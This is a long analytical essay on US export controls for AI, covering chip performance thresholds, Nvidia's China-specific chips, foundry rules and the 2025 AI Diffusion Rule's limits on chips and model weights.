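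According to the law firm WSGR, a program that lacked any one of these features was probably outside the control. An already trained model that only searched images did not meet the third criterion. A program whose users typed commands instead of clicking on a screen did not meet the first, although it could train an equally good network. A seller could avoid the control by redesigning its product, but not by splitting it into pieces that worked together. Few programs can have met all four criteria, and a foreign army had no particular need for a program that did.

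The rule defined the software very narrowly but made few other distinctions. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, so selling to a British mapping company required one just as selling to a Chinese military laboratory did. Only shipments to the US government were exempt. The criteria also did not separate military from civilian work. BIS's examples of objects a user might identify were vehicles and houses, which interest insurers and city planners as well as armies.

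BIS imposed this control through a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, in which Y stands for a letter from A to E that marks the type of item. BIS created the series in 2012 for items that seem to need control but fit no existing entry. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy justifies control. The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has asked the relevant international group to adopt the control. Any further extension needs a published decision by the head of BIS. If the listing expires, the item becomes EAR99, the label for ordinary goods. The series attracted attention again in 2026 as a possible way to control AI models.

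The United States proposed the geospatial control to Wassenaar, but the pandemic kept the group from formally convening in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explained this when it extended the listing to January 6, 2023, the second and last ordinary extension.

The control then appears to have lapsed. In June 2026 the regulations still listed January 6, 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99, and recorded no later amendment. The table still lists the software, but it also lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so being listed does not mean that a control is in force.

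### Flynn's case for controlling chipmaking instead

A month after the geospatial rule, Matheny's colleague Carrick Flynn published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It expands the argument of Matheny's letter, so the two are not independent opinions.

Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a "machinist shop" for making specialized tools. Just as one shop can make parts for a tractor or a missile, the same software can serve civilian or military purposes, so there is no separate military version for officials to control. Companies also give this software away because users improve it and future employees learn it. Unlike sellers of expensive software, who try to prevent copying, these companies want it copied as widely as possible.

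Flynn thought narrower controls made sense for finished products, such as censorship or surveillance systems. Their makers earn money by selling them and so have their own reasons to limit copying. Flynn thought existing rules, with some natural extensions, already covered these products.

Chipmaking machines were a much better target, according to Flynn. Officials can define and track them easily, and smugglers cannot send them electronically. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 94 percent of the world market. A single firm made the machines for the most advanced step, printing circuits with light, and it produced a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Abdelhady notes that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment.

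Flynn opposed broader controls on the chips themselves until stronger equipment controls were in place, arguing that China would otherwise build its own chip industry. Flynn's evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, China used a domestic design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. One supercomputer is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it shows that a chip control can give local suppliers a guaranteed customer.

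The 2018 notice supports Flynn's view of general software, since BIS searched for a workable control on AI as a field and never issued one. Intrusion software is a harder case because it is the kind of specialized product Flynn considered suitable for control, yet the United States had still not put the 2013 entry into force when Flynn wrote. The rule became tolerable only once it took account of users and permission as well as what the software did. The geospatial rule covered so little that its three years offer hardly any evidence about whether narrow software controls work.

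Flynn's description of trained models is now the most outdated part of the argument. Flynn wrote that each could serve only "a single, narrow purpose", which was true of most AI products in 2020. The leading models of 2026 write software, translate and do research, and the developers of closed-weight ones guard the weights because they make money by selling access. Flynn did not consider models that were as general as the machinist shop but guarded like a commercial product. OpenAI had provided an early example in 2019, when it at first declined to release its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, but Flynn mentions the episode only for the outcry it caused among researchers. The argument about copying still holds for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

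Two other CSET researchers, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, later proposed relying on the existing catch-all controls for models such as GPT-4, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls*. These controls depend on the buyer and the purpose, so officials would not have to define which models are dangerous. But they work only if the seller knows something about the buyer, and a developer that posts a model's weights online usually doesn't know who downloads them.

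## Chip speed limits, 2022 and 2023

Flynn had advised Washington to control chipmaking machines first and leave most chips alone until those controls were in place. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of both to China. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it acted because China was using advanced computers to plan military operations, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens.

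An official cannot tell from a chip how it will be used. Existing controls on weapons work generally applied only when the seller knew what the buyer was doing, and BIS argued that sellers often could not know. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, so a chip sold to an internet company might end up being used in a missile program. BIS therefore set a limit that applied regardless of what the seller knew about the buyer. Any chip above it needed a license for export to China, with a presumption of denial, even if the customer was civilian.

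### The two-part test of October 2022

A chip fell under the new code, 3A090, if it met two conditions. The first was a processing speed score of 4,800 or more. The exporter calculated this score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved (how many binary digits each one has). Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels this out.

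The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange partial results, so slow links leave them idle. The condition did not count traffic between a chip and its memory, an omission that later became important.

BIS evidently set the limits with Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, in mind. The A100's data sheet lists 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying either figure in trillions by its bit length gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The sheet also lists a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

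### The A800 and the H800

One month later Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported effort by an American company to make an advanced processor that fit the new rules. The A800 was an A100 with slower links, which ran at 400 gigabytes per second according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. It still scored 4,992 for processing, but a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, and the A800 met only the one for processing.

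Nvidia then did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor, and called the Chinese version the H800. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* puts the H800's at around 300, though DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the chip, later gave 400. The H800 kept the H100's AI arithmetic speed, which scores 15,832 on the processing test, more than three times the limit. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800.

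CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* classifies these chips as "legal circumvention". The label is fair, although a company that designs a product to stay under a published limit is also complying with it.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the best public record of what the H800 could do. It describes a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if run continuously. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as the leading closed-weight models of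 the time.

Moving data between chips was a serious problem, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around it. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, sent each token to at most four machines, and scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit. Not all of this effort was due to export controls, since much of it concerned the network between machines, which Nvidia had not slowed. But it shows that slower links made training harder without stopping a good engineering team from training a leading model.

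### The formulas of October 2023

BIS had reached a similar view of the H800 a year before DeepSeek's report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on October 17 of that year, says the bureau had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well as those inside them. The new version of 3A090 dropped link speed and used two other measures:

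TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The basic step in AI arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add a third. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps a chip can theoretically do per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is counted as two operations on data sheets. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its applicable area, in square millimeters, includes only logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

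A chip falls under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which the rule doesn't count. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion operations or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The die measures 814 square millimeters (Nvidia 2022), so the density is 19.4. The H100 therefore meets both of 3A090.a's tests by a wide margin. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that the H100 exceeds the TPP threshold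 almost tenfold, apparently measuring from 1,600 rather than 4,800.

The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But its density would still be 19.4, so it would remain in 3A090.a. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600. The density threshold was an improvement on the computer controls of the 1990s, which could not stop buyers from clustering small machines.

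For the H20, Nvidia instead kept the large die but disabled most of its computing power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. Dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) also reports.

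The H20 fits none of the four rows. Its TPP is too low for the first, and its density is too low for the second. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the third, and its density is below the 3.2 required for the fourth. A chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have met the fourth row's density threshold. The rule was aimed at small, dense chips, so it favored large chips that were mostly idle, such as the H20.

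| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 300 to 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the new rule, which also covered Intel's Gaudi2, as a "don't even bother" message to any chip designer in the world considering a fast chip for China. On November 9, 23 days after the rule's announcement, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20 and two smaller ones. AMD followed with the MI308.

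The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to several dozen other countries, mainly because BIS worried about diversion to China. Applications for countries outside Group D:5 and Macau usually got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Sales to such a buyer required a license anywhere in the world. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, and exporters could look up where a company had its headquarters.

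### Chips for gamers and chips for data centers

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and they get faster every year. A fixed speed limit would eventually have covered ordinary gaming computers, just as the limits of the 1990s came to cover office PCs. BIS therefore also distinguished chips by the market their makers intended them for.

A chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. If its TPP was 4,800 or more, the 2023 rule let an exporter send it to China under a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter had to have a written purchase order and notify BIS, which had 25 days to consult other departments and could refuse. Data-center chips in 3A090.b could use the same exception, but those in 3A090.a could not. Military buyers could not receive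 chips under the exception. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* later clarified that the notice requirement also applied to computers containing chips that needed notice. The procedure closely resembles the ten-day notice that Congress created for computers in 1997.

A chip's intended market can determine whether 3A090 applies to it. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6.5 needs a license if its maker sells it for data centers, and BIS will probably refuse that license. The same chip is exempt from 3A090 if it is sold for games.

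This distinction depends on the seller's plans and advertising, which are easy to check but have little to do with the silicon. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia made the L20, a smaller chip than the H20 for Chinese data centers, from a design called AD102. Nvidia used the same design in its top gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090. That card had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia soon released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. A buyer can put gaming cards in a data center, though they have less memory and slower links than data-center chips.

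BIS seems to have known that the limit was imprecise. It asked the public how to "more granularly cover" chips that would raise no concern about training large AI systems.

### Memory

TPP measures how fast a chip computes. But when a chip runs a language model, it often spends more time waiting for data than computing, because it has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, enough to go through all the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights 48 times. The H20 can read 4 trillion, enough for 57 times, or 19 percent more. This is close to the estimate by Patel and colleagues that the H20 would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

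The advantage shrinks when a chip handles many requests at once, because it then reads each weight once for several users, and computing speed matters more. Training also depends mostly on computing speed, and the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 by that measure. To repeat DeepSeek's training run in the same 57 days, a company would need about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s, if it used them equally well. At $12,000 each, the price Wccftech reports, the H20s would cost about $164 million. So the 2023 rule made training in China much more expensive but still let Chinese companies buy an excellent chip for running models.

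In December 2024 BIS added a paragraph to 3A090 for high-bandwidth memory, which fast AI chips use and which consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes this memory as critical for data centers and AI development. The new paragraph covers stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of their area, a ratio much like performance density.

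This restriction hurt Chinese companies that wanted to buy memory for their own processors. It did not affect the H20, because the new paragraph excluded memory already packaged with a processor. For several months, Chinese firms could still buy 96 gigabytes of the best memory attached to an American chip, even though they could not freely buy that memory separately.

### Making factories check the designers

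A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It receives a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and may have no data sheet from which to calculate TPP. Under the 2023 rule, an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign that the chip might need a license, if the order came from a company based in China or a buyer in one of the restricted countries. The foundry could resolve the doubt by finding out what the chip was.

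In late 2024 it emerged that TSMC, the largest foundry, had made processors that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing methods was a data-center chip under 3A090.a. A foundry could set the presumption aside if BIS had approved or authorized the chip's designer. It could also do so if the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and had been packaged either by an approved company or by the foundry itself outside China. Foundries also had to collect information about designers who were not yet approved and report it to BIS.

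Transistor count is a proxy for TPP, which is a proxy for military danger. But a foundry or packaging company can check the transistor count without relying on the designer's claims, which is what BIS needed after the Huawei case. Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, the transistor limit also has scheduled increases to allow for technical progress. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

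### Objections to the speed limits

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in the 2023 rule. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule and that other companies would "over-comply", turning away legal business to be safe. Another noted that the processing test relied on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. BIS rejected the first complaint but accepted the second, and worked out the TPP formula with a technical committee that advises it. It also replied that focused controls can be more complicated than a ban on a whole country. Most attempts at granularity do add complexity, and companies bear much of the cost.

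A more basic objection was that China's weapons mostly use older chips. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons but said advanced chips were critical for the most advanced ones, and for the supercomputers that help design them. This answer is reasonable, but it means the rule has to restrict a very large civilian market to reach a fairly small number of military computers.

Commenters also warned that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap left by the controls. BIS said it had chosen items that China needed but did not make. But by November 2023, several big Chinese internet companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Patel and colleagues placed between the A100 and the H100 in performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei still cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The commenters' warning and the paper's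 view of Huawei can both be right, because a protected home market can help a company grow without making it equal to the market leader.

The main strength of a speed limit is that it is easy to apply. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so the manufacturer can hardly dispute the figure. A license officer can classify a chip in minutes without having to decide whether a Chinese university is telling the truth about its research. This simplicity was a sensible goal after the trouble that sellers and inspectors had with end uses in the 1990s.

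But chip designers can also use a published limit to work out exactly what they may sell. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tried to discourage this in December 2023, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 needed no license until April 2025, about 16 months later.

The chip limits also did not restrict how many permitted chips a company could buy. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion. Together, these chips would have had the computing speed of about 194,000 H100s.

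One BIS rule did depend on quantity. Since 2022, exporters had needed a license for chips they knew were going into a supercomputer in China, even if the chips were below the speed limits. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H20 does 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so about 4,550 of them in that space would count as a supercomputer.

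The Institute for Progress believes that Tencent very likely broke this rule with H20s, and that DeepSeek probably did too with the machine it used to train V3. The claim about DeepSeek is uncertain. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a number that is public only because the company chose to publish it. If each chip matched the 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second on the H100's data sheet, together they would reach only 137 petaflops. DeepSeek would have been over the limit only if it had more chips in the same space, or if faster, less precise arithmetic also counts.

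## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. BIS's 2022 and 2023 limits on chip speed had applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule extended the license requirement for the fastest chips (those in 3A090.a) to the whole world. It also added 41 pages of exceptions, quotas and conditions, along with the first export control on model weights. It was the most detailed control on computing the United States had written, but BIS never enforced it.

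### Three groups of countries

Like the computer controls of 1996, the rule sorted countries by risk. The regulatory text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), lists 18 allies and partners that could buy almost freely. Ten were members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS kept its presumption of denial for 25 embargoed destinations, including China, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. All other countries fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the other 17 members of the European Union.

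Buyers in the 18 allied countries could use a license exception if they signed a statement promising not to pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. A buyer's parent company, if it had one, also had to be headquartered in the group, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation for 2025 to 2027, then apply a "policy of denial". Each application needed a purchase order, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on the order, for one year. This made it hard for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might want later.

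### Counting computing power

The allocations limited total computing power. To find out how much of an allocation a shipment would use, an exporter added up the TPP of every chip in it, so a chip twice as fast counted twice as much. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The country allocation of 790 million TPP therefore comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000 advanced chips. The table converts the rule's other quantities the same way.

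| Quantity in the rule | TPP (millions) | H100s (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order shipment the seller had to report in advance | 3.2 | 200 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
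| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The H800s in DeepSeek's training run averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second each. At that rate, 50,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, while 1,700 chips would need more than five and a half years. So the small-order exception let universities and hospitals buy plenty of computing power but was of little use to anyone who wanted to train a very large model quickly. Small orders did not count against the country's allocation, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be small.

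The exception relied on buyers to report their own purchases. Each buyer certified that it was still under its annual limit and notified BIS when it reached the limit. BIS counted subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent company's limit, so a firm could not get a higher limit by setting up subsidiaries. But without a license, a smuggler using 30 front companies with no visible connection to one another could have bought 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's whole three-year allocation.

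*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that every country in the middle group got the same allocation, whatever its size. That was about one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and about one for every 29,000 in India. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances about security and export controls. H20s didn't count toward the allocations because they were too slow to be controlled under 3A090.

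### Vetted data center operators

Large data centers could get chips through a separate route. BIS already had a program for validated end users, companies that it vets once so that suppliers can ship to them without applying for a license each time. The Diffusion Rule split the data center part of that program in two.

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries could become universal validated end users. They could build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, as long as they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the allied group, including the United States, and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home.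 It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

Companies from any non-embargoed country could apply for national validated end user status, which covered one country at a time and came with the quotas in the table. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS set these quotas one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need for training.

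Chips bought by validated end users did not count against a country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A middle-group country could have had 50,000 H100s held by unvetted companies, up to 320,000 more for each national validated end user, and additional chips in American-owned data centers. The allocation therefore capped only what unvetted buyers could hold. This was a sensible use of a quota because it gave companies a reason to submit to vetting and left a modest supply for those that did not.

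To pass the vetting, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Its server rooms could not have windows. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or military of an embargoed country. It also had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment, and could not let customers use its chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

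Operators also had to report twice a year how many chips they had in each facility. National validated end users had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since the delay would be too long if someone had moved a chip to another continent.

Validated end users could not train the largest models outside the allied group, or rent chips to companies from outside the group to train them. They could still let anyone outside the prohibited groups use a finished model, because BIS did not want to restrict foreign data centers more tightly than American ones.

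### The control on model weights

The rule's new code for models, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights, or "parameters", of a closed-weight model trained with 10^26 "or more" operations, as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra. Exporting the weights to any country required a license, with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the allied group.

A license exception let allied companies receive the weights, and store them in a middle-group country if the facility there met the main security standards. An American developer could therefore have run its model in its own data center in Brazil, but would probably not have received a license to give the weights to a Brazilian company. The rule also exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies from the usual deemed-export rules, so an Indian engineer at an American developer could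 have kept working with the weights.

The control extended to models trained abroad. If a company in the United Arab Emirates had trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to US rules because the chips were. The weights would have remained subject to those rules even if the company had compressed them or trained them a little further.

Some of the security standards dealt with theft of model weights over a network. If an attacker could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined service, such as answering users' requests. For a model with 2.8 trillion one-byte weights, this rule covered any connection that could carry more than about 178 kilobytes per second.

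4E091 did not cover open-weight models, and the White House emphasized that the rule did not inhibit their publication. A developer that could not send its weights to a bank in Poland could therefore legally have posted them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. Few companies would publish the weights of a product they sell, but doing so remained a business decision for the developer.

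The best open model also affected the threshold for closed ones. BIS did not want to control a closed model if buyers could download something just as good. It therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. In effect,

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open model.

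If developers would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt from the controls. Developers could work this out themselves or ask BIS to confirm it.

The text compares numbers of operations, which makes it narrower than Morrison Foerster's description of an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one. If an efficient developer publishes an excellent model that took only 10^25 operations, the number "needed" to match it may well be below 10^26, which leaves the threshold unchanged. An inefficient closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations could then need a license even if it was worse than the open one. The adjustment therefore worked only as long as better open models also needed more computation.

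BIS had a separate test for companies that trained an open model further and kept the result private. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the result was controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if the total was 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could have contributed up to 5 × 10^25 without the result being controlled. Validated end users could fine-tune a controlled model outside the allied group, using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training.

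### Training compute as a proxy

Perkins Coie reports that BIS chose training compute because the agency considered it a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A developer can calculate compute before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The threshold of 10^26 operations was also too high to affect small companies. At the training speed DeepSeek achieved and the chip rental price it assumed, that much compute would cost about $170 million, which very few developers could spend on a single model.

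The computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, which is a problem for a compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which came out shortly before the rule and rivaled the leading closed models, was trained with only about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. 4E091 would not have covered V3 because it was an open-weight model, but a closed developer could have been equally efficient.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, further weakens the link between training computation and capability. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with far less training, so it will fall below a threshold unless regulators also count the computation used to train the large model. Developers can also improve results by having a finished model work through a problem at length before it answers. That computation doesn't count as training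 because it happens when the model is used.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote it in response to an OpenAI proposal to base voluntary limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower values are better. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

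*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is only indirect evidence against the 10^26 threshold, because the figures concern loss, and operations in the second stage do count toward training compute.

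Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, and thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

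If BIS had enforced 4E091 with its original threshold, the rule would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic would not have needed a license under that code to send those models' weights to a company in India or China, though the controls on weapons work and military users would still have applied. Since Anthropic keeps its weights private and had no wish to send them to anyone, the larger practical effect would have been that the rule's security standards for storing controlled weights did not apply to those models.

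The threshold might still have covered the strongest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that the models below the threshold included several versions of Opus, a smaller but still very capable line. If this is right, 4E091 would have covered Anthropic's largest models but missed those just below them.

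Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is easy to measure. Developers can measure it easily, but they usually keep the figure secret, and Anthropic says outsiders had generally overestimated it. Developers classified their own models under the Diffusion Rule, and BIS would have needed access to their records to check the classifications.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new methods bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. Companies with the most chips therefore gain the most from better algorithms. This is a much stronger argument for limiting how many chips a company can buy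 than for setting a threshold for a single training run.

One response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for laws on large AI developers, according to another Chinese outlet, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. But at DeepSeek's costs, 10^25 operations cost only $17 million, which many more companies can afford, and V3 itself would still fall below the threshold. Any fixed number will need frequent revision, as the MTOPS limits of the 1990s did.

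### Arguments over the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was designed to spread American AI abroad while keeping it under US control. BIS wrote that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical and biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of validated users. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" while the most advanced training stayed in the United States and allied countries. The worldwide requirement would also have made smuggling harder, because a Chinese buyer could no longer set up a company in an unrestricted country and order unlimited chips.

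BIS thought a three-year schedule would make the controls predictable for industry. Before 2025, a cloud company that wanted to build in one of the restricted Gulf states had to apply for licenses without knowing how many chips the United States would eventually allow there, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it could look up that number.

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Steptoe reports that several prominent American technology firms said the rule would hold back American business without addressing the security concerns. EU officials worried about their access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Their worry was justified, because the rule divided the EU's single market, where companies can normally move goods freely. A French company could buy chips without limit, while a Polish one had to share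 a national allocation, even though both countries belong to the EU and NATO.

When the Trump administration announced the repeal, the Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The last objection seems to me the strongest, because most of the countries in the middle group had done nothing to help China obtain chips.

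 Portugal, for example, was in the same category as Malaysia, which BIS later singled out for its high risk of diversion.

### Detail and precision

A rule can be very detailed without separating harmful trade from harmless trade any better, as the national allocation shows. BIS specified the allocation in TPP and planned to track each country's use of it on a public dashboard, but the figure was the same for a country with a few hundred thousand people as for one with more than a billion. It did not depend on how many chips had gone missing in a country or what local companies did with their chips. Once Switzerland's allocation ran out, a cloud provider there that wanted chips would have faced a policy of denial, however harmless its customers were.

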